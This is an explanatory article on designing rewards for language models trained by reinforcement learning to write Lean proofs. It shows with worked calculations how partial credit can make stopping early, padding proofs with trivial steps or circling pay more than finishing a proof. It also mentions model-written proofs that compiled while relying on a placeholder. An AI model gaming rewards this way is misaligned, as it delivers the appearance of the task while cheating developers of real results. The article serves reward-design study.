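# When partial credit outweighs a rare finished proof in training theorem provers

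## What is rewarded when a model learns to prove theorems?

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. These programs, called proof assistants, include Lean, Isabelle and Coq. Language models can now write such proofs, and one way to train them is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a theorem, a program assigns each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

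The obvious approach is to reward a model only when the proof assistant accepts its proof. On hard theorems nearly every attempt fails, so developers often add a small reward for attempts that get partway. This can backfire, because if full proofs are rare enough, a model that reliably earns the small reward will have a higher average reward than one that occasionally proves the theorem. Whether this happens can mostly be calculated from the size of each reward and how often each model earns it.

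### A short proof in Lean

A formal statement is a theorem written in the proof assistant's language. A tutorial chapter, Lean's *Tactics*, begins with a very small one: given a proof of A and a proof of B, prove "A and B and A". (The chapter uses the letters p and q; A and B keep p free for a probability.)

```
theorem test (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
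  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The top line is the statement. The names `ha` and `hb` stand for the given proofs of A and B, and the symbol ∧ means "and". Everything after `by` is the proof, and each of its five lines is a tactic, a command that Lean follows to build the next piece of the proof.

A goal is a claim that still lacks a proof. The proof starts with one goal, A ∧ B ∧ A. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of X and a proof of Y together make a proof of "X and Y", so it replaces the goal with two smaller subgoals, A and B ∧ A. Then `exact ha` closes the subgoal A, because `ha` is a proof of A. The next `apply And.intro` splits B ∧ A, and the last two lines close the pieces. The number of open goals runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It is a crude measure of progress because it rises twice even in this correct proof.

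The tactics are instructions for building the proof, which is a longer object in Lean's core language called the proof term. A two-line script (`apply And.intro ha`, then `exact And.intro hb ha`) produces exactly the same term as the five lines above.

Between the text and an accepted theorem lie several stages, which Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator runs the tactics and translates the result into the core language. Finally the kernel, a small type checker, tests whether the resulting term obeys the rules of the logic. A text can fall short at different points along this route:

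- An unbalanced bracket stops the parser.
- Writing `exact hb` for the subgoal A is good syntax, but the elaborator rejects it, since `hb` proves something else.
- A script that ends after `exact ha` contains two tactics that both work, and it still leaves B ∧ A open, so there is no proof.

The kernel only checks proof terms. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness, because the kernel rejects any bad term the tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, notes that a program of any complexity may produce a proof without adding to what a user has to trust. A language model is such a program, so nobody needs to understand how it found a proof to rely on the result. However, an accepted proof can still be incomplete. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found model-written proofs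 that compiled successfully but relied on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so a careful developer also audits the axioms behind each proof.

### Attempts and expected return

A policy is the rule a model uses to choose what to write next. It gives a probability to each possible continuation, and training changes those probabilities. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes proof writing as a sequence of decisions. The state is the partial proof, and each action appends a single tactic to it. An attempt runs from the bare theorem statement until the model stops or hits a limit.

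That limit is the step budget, H, the largest number of tactics or turns allowed in one attempt. For the theorem above, the long script needs an H of at least 5 and the short one at least 2. In some systems, the model writes the whole proof before Lean checks anything. Their developers usually cap the length of the text instead, so H is however many tactics fit. Kim and Yun, for example, allow 1,024 tokens (short chunks of text) per proof and 15 seconds of checking.

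The return of an attempt is the sum of the rewards it collects, possibly with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps later counts as about 0.82. With γ = 1 the timing makes no difference, and that is the simplest case to start from.

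Attempts vary because the policy is random. The expected return is the average return over all the attempts the policy might make, weighted by their probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to try to raise this average. A developer who wants proofs hopes that raising it will also produce more of them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | kernel-verified reward: the payment at the end of an attempt, made only if the kernel accepts the complete proof |
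| p | success probability: the chance that one attempt by a given policy at a given theorem ends in an accepted proof |
| H | step budget: the largest number of tactics or turns in one attempt |
| γ | discount factor: the weight that a reward loses or keeps per step of delay |

p depends on both the policy and the theorem. The same theorem may have p = 0.9 for one model and p = 0.001 for another, and p changes during training. Nobody observes it directly. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated it from eight attempts at each statement, and trained only on statements where between one in eight and one in two attempts succeeded. Eight is a small sample. When p = 0.05, all eight attempts fail about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the theorem then looks the same as one the model cannot prove at all.

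### Why developers pay for less than a proof

The simplest scheme rewards only the outcome. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one reward if Lean validated the entire proof and one penalty otherwise, whether the cause was a type mismatch, an infinite loop or an unproved goal. They ignored warnings and did not reward individual steps.

When only finished proofs are rewarded, an attempt that gets nine steps right and fails on the tenth receives the same reward as gibberish. The algorithm can still learn if some attempts succeed, by making those more probable. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and it has no reason to favor one attempt over another. This problem is especially clear in GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. Ji and colleagues drop any theorem from training when all or none of its sampled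 attempts succeed, and they report that usable problems become scarce at the harder levels, partly for this reason. Developers would most like the model to learn from these harder theorems.

Partial credit is any reward for something short of an accepted proof, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. The main kinds reward different stages of progress toward a proof.

The reward for valid form is the easiest to earn. Ji and colleagues include a format reward (0.2 in their example) alongside a compilation reward (1.0 in the example). An attempt can lay out its reasoning and code as the prompt requires and still contain no proof. A reward for Lean code that parses would be about as easy to earn, since the parser doesn't check whether a step is true.

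Rewarding error-free tactics comes closer to rewarding mathematics, because a tactic that Lean elaborates without error is a sound step even if the proof is never finished. Kim and Yun use this to score each tactic. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and every tactic from the first error on scores −0.1. Partial credit here therefore means a smaller penalty. Kim and Yun also apply each score to its own tactic instead of adding the scores over the attempt, as the definition of return does.

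A sound step can still be useless, as an example from Kim and Yun shows. On a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions on the integers that satisfy an equation, their trained model plugged nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. The call failed because the remaining goal involved an unknown function and was outside what `omega` can handle. The scoring rule penalized that call and what followed it more heavily than the long series of steps before it, even though those steps had made no progress.

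Closed subgoals look like better evidence of progress. Ji and colleagues tried a score that compares the number of open goals before and after a tactic:

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

For the five-line proof above, this formula gives 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The two-line version gets 0 and 1, although Lean builds the same proof term from both. The scheme gives this bonus only when the complete proof succeeds. It can rank one accepted proof above another but cannot reward an unfinished attempt, so it is not partial credit in the sense used here. Giving the same bonus to failed attempts would carry different risks.

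The fourth kind would reward proved lemmas. Lean's `have` tactic states an intermediate fact and opens a new subgoal for it, and a reward could go to each such fact the model proves. This is valuable guidance if the fact is the hard middle step of the theorem, but Lean will also certify a trivial fact like 1 = 1, so the reward needs some judgment of relevance. Vamshi and Yang have a language model grade proposed subgoals from 0 to 100 for roughly this purpose, though they use the grades to guide a search by fixed models, not as a training reward.

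### What the kernel does and does not ensure

The model earns R only if the kernel accepts its proof. However long the model trains, it cannot earn R with a persuasive paragraph or a nearly finished argument. This is an advantage over tasks in which a person or another model grades the answer and may accept a fluent mistake.

Pursuing R does not always give the highest expected return. Expected return adds up every reward the developer gives, and the kernel affects neither the size of the other rewards nor how often the model succeeds. A training run may therefore never give R for a bad proof and still favour a policy that never earns R. Kim and Yun relate their tactic scores to a known way of adding rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged, but they state that they claim no such guarantee for their own scheme.

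The smallest example has two policies and one theorem, with R = 1 and γ = 1. In this example, the developer also gives a reward of 0.2 for an unfinished attempt in which every tactic runs without error.

A proof-seeking policy tries to complete the proof, which requires using tactics that may fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability p = 0.05 and otherwise ends in an error, which earns nothing. A credit-collecting policy writes one or two harmless tactics and stops, earning the 0.2 partial credit every time.

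- Proof-seeking: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05
- Credit-collecting: 1 × 0.2 = 0.20

Over a hundred attempts, the proof-seeking policy produces about five proofs and earns 5 points of reward. The credit-collecting policy produces no proofs and earns 20 points. By reward, the only measure the training algorithm uses, the credit-collecting policy is four times as good, even though a proof earns five times as many points as partial credit.

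The result depends on both the size of the partial credit and how much of it the model loses by trying for the proof and failing. If the 0.2 were a format reward, which both policies could collect on every attempt whether or not the proof succeeded, proof-seeking would average 0.25 against 0.20 and would stay ahead for any p above zero.

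## How likely must a proof be before attempting it pays?

At p = 0.05, the proof-seeking policy lost badly when unfinished attempts without errors earned a reward of 0.2, but it won with a format reward of the same size. In both cases, the same formula gives the success probability at which the two policies tie.

Keep γ = 1, so that timing plays no role, and suppose that the credit-collecting policy never finishes a proof. Besides R, the formula needs three average amounts of partial credit:

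- A is what the credit-collecting policy earns per attempt. (This A is a number and has nothing to do with the proposition A in the Lean example.)
- s is the partial credit that the proof-seeking policy earns when it succeeds, on top of R.
- f is what the proof-seeking policy earns when it fails.

A proof-seeking attempt returns R + s with probability p and f with probability 1 − p. Its expected return is therefore

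p(R + s) + (1 − p)f = f + p(R + s − f)

In the form on the right, the policy gets f whatever happens, and a success adds R + s − f. Setting this equal to A and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (A − f) / (R + s − f)

Proof-seeking has a higher expected return than credit-collecting when p is above p*, and a lower one when p is below it. This assumes that a finished proof has a higher return than a failed attempt, so the denominator is positive. In the example with the 0.2 reward, A = 0.2, R = 1, and s and f are both 0, so p* = 0.2. A policy that proves the theorem one time in twenty has p = 0.05, well below this threshold, so credit-collecting has the higher expected return.

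If A is at least R + s, then p* is at least 1, and even a policy that proves the theorem every time can't earn more by seeking a proof. If f is larger than A, then p* is negative, and seeking a proof earns more even if it never succeeds.

### Forgone credit

The numerator, A − f, is the forgone credit, which is how much more partial credit the credit-collecting policy earns than a failed proof-seeking attempt. The table below uses R = 1 and assumes that a finished proof earns as much partial credit as the credit-collecting policy, so s = A.

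| A | f | Forgone credit | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.444 |

The third and fifth rows have the same p*, although the partial credit is four times as large in the fifth. When s = A, the formula reduces to p* = g / (R + g), where g is the forgone credit, so p* doesn't depend on the overall level of partial credit. Attempting a proof therefore requires a lower chance of success when failed attempts keep most of a 0.8 reward than when they lose a 0.2 reward at the first error. If f = A, any positive p is enough.

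The format reward of Ji and colleagues (0.2, against 1.0 for compiling) comes close to that case, but the two policies might not earn it equally often. A proof-seeking policy may write a long argument and reach the 16,000-token limit before closing its code block. Suppose one in ten of its failures ends that way and a failed compilation earns 0. Then f = 0.18, the forgone credit is 0.02 and p* is about 0.02. Even if every failure lost the format reward, p* would be only 0.167. Ji and colleagues train on statements where at least one in eight sampled attempts succeeded, so most of their training set would probably be above the threshold even then.

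For rewards tied to tactics, f depends on how the developer treats an attempt that goes wrong partway. For example, an attempt might fail at the seventh of ten tactics, with A = s = 0.2 and R = 1. If the developer rewards only error-free attempts, f = 0 and p* = 0.167. If the developer instead rewards the share of tactics before the first error, the attempt earns six tenths of the credit, which raises f to 0.12 and lowers p* to 0.074.

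Kim and Yun's rule is of the second sort, and averaging its tactic scores over the attempt gives a rough idea of the incentive. The failed attempt has six tactics at −0.05 and four at −0.1, for an average of −0.07. An unfinished attempt with no faulty tactic averages −0.05, and an accepted proof averages 1. On the tactic scores alone, p* = 0.02 / 1.07, or a little under 2%, and some theorems will have a lower p than that.

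### Penalties for failure

A developer can also subtract something for failing, as Zhang and colleagues did for every proof that Lean did not validate. Suppose that every attempt without an accepted proof costs a penalty c. The credit-collecting policy always pays it, and the proof-seeking policy pays it with probability 1 − p:

- Credit-collecting: A − c
- Proof-seeking: p(R + s) + (1 − p)(f − c) = f + p(R + c + s − f) − c

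Both lines end in −c, which cancels when we compare them and leaves the original comparison with R + c in place of R. Penalizing every failed attempt by c therefore has exactly the same effect as raising the reward for a proof by c. The penalty is equivalent to subtracting c from the reward for every attempt and adding it back for those that succeed.

With A = s = 0.2, f = 0 and p = 0.05, the numbers are:

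| Scheme | Proof-seeking | Credit-collecting | Lead of credit-collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, no penalty | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| R = 1, penalty of 1 | −0.89 | −0.80 | 0.09 |
| R = 2, no penalty | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The last two schemes have different returns but the same lead and the same p* of 0.091. Which scheme the developer picks therefore doesn't affect the choice between these two policies, even though the penalty looks much harsher.

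The equivalence holds only if the credit-collecting policy receives the penalty too. A developer might reasonably decide to penalize only attempts that contain an error. The credit-collecting policy writes two harmless tactics and stops, so it avoids the penalty, while f falls by c. With c = 1, the break-even probability rises from 0.167 to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. This makes stopping early much more attractive, although the developer meant to discourage bad tactics.

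In question answering, developers deliberately discourage attempts that are unlikely to succeed. They often prefer that a model say "I don't know" rather than guess when it doesn't know an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.75, a mistake scores −3. Abstaining takes the place of collecting partial credit here, so A = 0, f = −3, R = 1 and s = 0. The break-even formula gives 3/4, the threshold given in the prompt.

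Different scores can create the same incentive. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a version in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a mistake earns 0. Adding 3 to each score in the first version and dividing by 4 produces these scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. At τ = 0.75, these are the first version's scores divided by 4. Adding a constant to the return of every attempt, or multiplying every return by the same positive number, never changes p*, so doubling R and all the partial credit together doesn't change which policy has the higher expected return.

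*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also points out that its scoring rule creates an incentive without ensuring that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The same caution applies to provers. p* describes which policy has the higher expected return, but training can push a model toward either policy without the model calculating p* or estimating p.

Raising a penalty can also fail because the two policies incur it a different number of times. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with two routes to a goal worth 1. The first route passes through one bad state and then always reaches the goal. The second usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but with some slip probability it ends in a bad state forever. The designer wants the second route because it is more likely to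 avoid bad states altogether, and tries to get it by applying a penalty r for each step in a bad state.

With a discount factor of 0.8, staying in a bad state forever costs r / (1 − 0.8) = 5r. If the slip probability is 0.1, the comparison is

- First route: 0.8 − r
- Second route: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5r = 0.72 − 0.5r

The second route has the higher return when r is above 0.16. If the slip probability is 0.3, the second route's return becomes 0.56 − 1.5r. The penalty then lowers its return more than the first route's, so no positive r makes it the better route. Littman and colleagues take this as evidence that reward sizes don't carry over from one environment to another, even when the desired behavior stays the same.

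A prover could have the same problem if its developer penalized each faulty tactic. Suppose a failed proof-seeking attempt contains five faulty tactics, and an unfinished attempt by the credit-collecting policy gets one penalty of the same size. Raising the penalty then helps proof-seeking only if 5(1 − p) is below 1, which requires p above 0.8.

### Every proof can outscore every failure and still lose

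Scoring every failure below every success does not necessarily solve the problem. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a method for training models on command-line tasks, adopted such a reward. Its earlier reward gave a fixed amount for each check an attempt passed and no bonus for completing the task, so R was effectively 0. In an audit of 4,352 attempts, failures had received 50.09% of all the reward, and 158 failures had scored 1 or more. The new reward keeps every failure below 1 and every success at 1 or above. Given the same checks passed on the same kind of task, a success scores exactly 1 more than a failure.

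Even so, *Terminal-RSI* does not claim that maximizing the new reward also maximizes the chance of success. If one policy always fails with a score of 0.9, and another scores 1.9 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the break-even formula shows that the second must succeed about 47% of the time to match the first's expected return. Each of its successes scores higher than any of the first policy's failures, but its zeros lower its average.

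Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, found a related problem in a grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. They drew 1,000 random reward functions, all of which ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5% of them, the policy with the highest return was plainly inferior to another policy, which did at least as well at every point in time, both at reaching the goal and at avoiding lava, and did better on at least one of the two at some point. A reward function can therefore rank outcomes correctly and still favor an inferior policy, because the differences in reward between outcomes determine which risks are worth taking.

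Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, work out how far this can go for one particular reward. Their tasks are long jobs in a computer workspace, such as building a clean database out of six months of messy retail records. There are no formal proofs, but a strict verifier plays a similar role by accepting or rejecting the submitted work. A separate program computes a progress score from 0 to 1 by comparing the files with the correct intermediate results. The reward for an attempt is

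1 if it passes + 0.25 × final progress score

A passing attempt has a progress score of 1 and earns 1.25, while a failing attempt earns at most 0.25. If outcomes on a task were certain, a policy that passes would always earn more than one that fails.

When success is a matter of chance, the less successful of two policies can have the higher expected return. Let the policies pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the smaller, and let m₁ and m₂ be the average progress scores of their failures. The lead of the less successful policy is

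0.25 × [(1 − p₁)m₁ − (1 − p₂)m₂] − 1.25 × (p₂ − p₁)

The first term is its advantage in partial credit and the second is what it loses by passing less often. The first term is largest when m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, so that one policy's failures are all but complete and the other's are empty. Even then, the lead is positive only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.2 × (1 − p₁)

The less successful policy can therefore have the higher expected reward only if the gap in success probability is below 0.2. If that policy succeeds half the time, the gap must be below 0.1. For a weight w on the progress score, the 0.2 limit becomes w / (1 + w), which is also the break-even probability for A = s = w, f = 0 and R = 1.

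A failed attempt can have an m₁ of 1. Hu and colleagues saw a case in which the model finished the work but never submitted it. That attempt had a progress score of 1 and earned only the 0.25.

In a less extreme example, one policy never passes but always ends with a progress score of 0.9, so it earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 per attempt. A second policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise ends at 0, so it earns an average of 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. The first policy earns more even though it never completes the task. If the second policy's failed attempts instead have an average progress score of m₂, it earns 0.125 + 0.225m₂, which exceeds 0.225 once m₂ is above about 0.44.

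In Hu and colleagues' measurements, real failures fall on both sides of that line. They graded 192 attempts at versions of the retail database task, all of which the verifier scored zero. The attempts tended to end at a few progress scores, including 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90. The table uses those scores for the second policy's failures, while the first policy still ends at 0.9 every time.

| Progress score of the second policy's failures | Its return at p = 0.1 | p* |
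|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.172 |
| 0.26 | 0.184 | 0.135 |
| 0.69 | 0.280 | 0.049 |
| 0.90 | 0.328 | 0 |

At 0.26, the model has partially loaded every table, and the second policy still scores below the first policy's 0.225. At 0.69, it has the database structure and the main records right, and the second policy easily beats the first. So the outcome depends heavily on how the more ambitious policy fails. It also depends on the scoring rule, which caps each stage's credit at the score of the weakest stage it depends on. A correct total computed from a wrong table therefore earns nothing. This prevents unearned credit, but it also lowers f for an attempt that makes one early mistake.

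The bound of 0.2 is loose for a weak model. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of these tasks in a single try, so almost any two policies compared at the start of training would have success rates less than 0.2 apart. In those cases, the reward scale alone cannot rule out the worse policy winning, though the bound doesn't imply that it will. The models that Hu and colleagues trained with this reward did pass more tasks than before.

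Hu and colleagues could have avoided this issue with an older technique, potential-based shaping. It rewards each gain in progress as it happens but treats the progress score of the final state as zero, which cancels all of that credit at the end. Every attempt then gets the same total partial credit, so the forgone credit and p* are both zero. But failed attempts also get identical rewards, so GRPO again learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues kept the final progress score for that reason, and they acknowledge that it changes the objective.

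### The same calculation for self-driving cars

Researchers on autonomous driving had already used a break-even calculation to check rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare three trips: the car stays parked, it drives successfully to its destination, or it crashes halfway there. They then find the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, which they call the indifference point:

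return when parked = p × return of a successful trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash

Staying parked is the safe option, so its return corresponds to A, while the return from a crash corresponds to f and the return from a successful trip to R + s. Solving for p gives the same formula as before. In one of their toy cases, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and success 10, so p = 5/20 = 0.25. Under that reward, a car that crashes on 70% of its trips has a higher expected return than one that never leaves.

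One of the published rewards they tested was for crossing an intersection. It gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, which makes its return 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and a car that stands still until the 20-second limit returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

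p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

That is about five successful crossings for each crash. On a path of roughly 20 meters, driving would earn more reward than staying parked even if the car crashed every 110 meters.

The second step of the test is to compare the indifference point with the risk that people would accept. Here 0.835 is far too low, yet it was one of the better results. Of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation, seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. The calculation depends on guesses about trip lengths and speeds, but they expect that other reasonable guesses would not change the overall picture.

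Unlike with the car, a developer who wants proofs would like p* to be close to zero, because a failed proof uses some computing time and hurts nobody. The remedy for the car, a larger error penalty, raises p*. If the collision penalty were 1,000 instead of 10, the indifference point for the intersection would rise to about 0.998, because a parked car never incurs that penalty. An error penalty for a prover would also raise p* if the credit-collecting policy escaped it, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

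The test needs only three returns, so a developer can run it before any training. Knox later helped develop a more general metric for whether a reward function matches the preferences it is supposed to express (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*).

Knox and colleagues also discuss an objection to heavy collision penalties. A car that still drives badly may learn, correctly, that staying parked has the higher return, and so never get the practice it needs to improve. Whether the penalty has this effect depends on how well the car drives at that stage. Likewise, the same reward scale can favor collecting partial credit early in a prover's training, when p is below p*, and attempting full proofs later, if p ever rises above p*.

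## How does the length of an attempt change the comparison?

The break-even formula uses three totals, A, s and f, and does not include the length of an attempt. But if a developer gives 0.02 for every valid tactic, the total partial credit depends on how many the policy writes, so the step budget H affects the reward. Length also affects the success probability p and, when the discount factor is below 1, the value of a finished proof.

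### Credit for every step

Suppose each valid tactic earns 0.02, a finished proof earns R = 1, an attempt can last H = 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). A policy that writes a hundred harmless tactics, such as `have` steps that prove 1 = 1, earns 2.0 without ever proving the theorem. A policy that always proves the theorem at step 20 earns 20 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.4. Its return is lower because the finished proof ends the attempt, so it gets no credit for the other 80 steps.

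If the credit is c per step and the proof takes k steps, finishing earns ck + R and collecting earns cH. Finishing has the higher return only if

R > c(H − k)

In the example, R must be above 1.6. Doubling the budget to 200 steps raises that threshold to 3.6, even though the theorem and the model are the same. Developers usually raise the step budget H to leave room for harder proofs, but with per-step credit this also increases the reward a model can collect without ever finishing a proof.

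The break-even formula assumes that a finished proof has a higher return than a failed attempt. That assumption fails here because a failed attempt that reaches the limit without an error earns 2.0, while a success at step 20 earns 1.4.

A policy that can reliably prove the theorem can earn even more, 3.0, by writing eighty harmless tactics before the twenty-step proof. The kernel accepts a proof with pointless steps as long as they are valid, so R does not penalize the padding.

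Researchers ran into this problem long before language models wrote proofs. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a row of positions where every step loses 1 point, a step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so 200 steps of this earn as much as the goal, and 400 steps earn twice as much.

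OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described circling as the optimal policy under that reward. OpenAI reports that the boat scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so circling would have been the better strategy even if the boat were certain to finish.

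Language models make the same mistake when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used them to design rewards for small grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave 0.02 for every forward step, so fifty steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. With partial credit designed by a person, it succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 2.3% with no partial credit.

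In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, a step away from the goal in Klassen's example loses the 3 points that a step toward it gained, and each round trip loses 2 points overall. Any loop ends in the state where it began, so with γ = 1 the shaping rewards around it cancel.

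A step budget complicates this because it can end an attempt in any state. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain that the credit for the last state remains in the return, and the policy can influence which state that is. Setting the final state's progress score to zero removes the incentive to end in a high-scoring state, but Hu and colleagues decided against doing so.

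### Longer proofs succeed less often

Suppose instead that each tactic independently has a 95% chance of being right, and that one wrong tactic ends the attempt. A proof of k tactics then succeeds with probability p = 0.95ᵏ. Suppose also that the credit-collecting policy earns 0.3 at its first step, while the proof-seeking policy earns only R, for a finished proof. With γ = 1, proof-seeking has the higher return if R is above 0.3 / p.

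| Tactics in the proof | p | R needed, γ = 1 | R needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 51 | 137 |

An R of 1 is enough for the ten-step proof and far too small for the other two.

The last column adds discounting. The 0.3 keeps its full value because it is received immediately, but R is received at the end and is discounted to 91%, 61% or 37% of its value. For the proof-seeking policy, a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as an extra 1% chance of failure at every step after the first.

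Discounting has the opposite effect on credit that builds up slowly. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of 0.02 rewards is worth only 2.0, and the first hundred are worth 1.27. The value of the certain proof at step 20 falls from 1.4 to 1.19, so the credit-collecting policy's lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.08. A lower discount factor therefore weakens the incentive to pad an attempt but strengthens the incentive to take an easy early reward and stop.

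According to *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, models that write a whole proof at once struggle with longer proofs because their success rate drops exponentially. But the table is only an illustration, since the risk is rarely spread evenly across tactics. If 99 tactics in a proof are routine and one has a 10% chance of being right, p is 0.1, not 0.006.

If Lean reports each error and the model can retry once with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 0.9975. The hundred-step proof then succeeds 78% of the time and takes about 105 tries on average. A step budget of exactly 100 would rule out nearly all of those retries, which is a good reason to raise H. But if the developer also gives credit for every valid step, the larger budget raises both p and A.

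Splitting a theorem into lemmas and proving them separately also shortens attempts. With the 95% figure, a model needs an average of 169 attempts to get one hundred-step proof. If the same proof divides into ten lemmas of ten steps, the model needs an average of fewer than two attempts per lemma, or about 17 short attempts in total. This assumes that the model already has the right lemmas, and finding them may be the hard part. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* trains models to find lemmas as well as prove them, and reports that this takes fewer samples than whole-proof generation.

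### The rewards in TacticZero

An early system called TacticZero combined a reward for proofs, credit for steps, a penalty for failure and discounting. Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, built it for HOL4, another proof assistant. It is not a language model. Several small neural networks choose which goal to work on, which of nine tactics to apply, and which arguments to give the tactic. The system learned without human proofs, and used these rewards:

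| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proves a theorem that it had been proving at an above-average rate | 5 |
| Proves any other theorem | 15 |
| Fails to prove the theorem | −5 |
| A tactic produces new subgoals | 0.1 |
| A tactic solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other result of a tactic | −0.1 |

The budget was 50 steps and the discount factor was 0.99.

Wu and colleagues recognize that rewarding progress could encourage an agent to collect reward for irrelevant progress that never leads to a proof. They explain that the penalty for failure makes the agent less inclined to do this. They also argue that repetition eventually stops earning reward, because repeatedly applying the same tactic to the same goal will at some point change nothing, and a step that changes nothing carries a penalty of 0.1.

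How much protection does this give? The following calculation is not theirs. It takes their reward values and assumes the worst case for proof-seeking, with γ = 1 for simplicity. The credit-collecting policy splits a goal in two, solves one half, splits the other half, and continues for all 50 steps. It always leaves one goal open. It earns 25 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.2 = 7.5 and pays the penalty of 5, so A = 2.5. When the proof-seeking policy fails, none of its 50 tactics achieves anything, so f = −5 − 5 = −10. Ignoring the small credits on the way to a successful proof,

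p* = (2.5 + 10) / (5 + 10) = 0.83

With the larger reward of 15, p* is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. Discounting has little effect here. If γ = 0.99 and the proof arrives at step 12, the two values are 0.86 and 0.48.

Without the penalty, however, A would be 7.5 and f would be −5. With R = 5, the formula would then give 12.5 / 10 = 1.25. Because this is above 1, even a policy that always proved the theorem would earn less than the credit-collecting policy.

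Whether anything like the worst case can happen depends on how long the easy progress lasts. In the next table, the credit-collecting policy makes progress for some number of steps, gaining an average of 0.15 per step, and then loses 0.1 on each remaining step.

| Steps with progress | A | p* with R = 5 | p* with R = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −7.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
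| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The argument about repetition is a reason to expect the cases in the lower rows. It covers only one tactic applied to one goal, so it doesn't rule out a long series of different splits. But with nine tactics and fairly simple theorems, 25 useful splits in a row seem unlikely.

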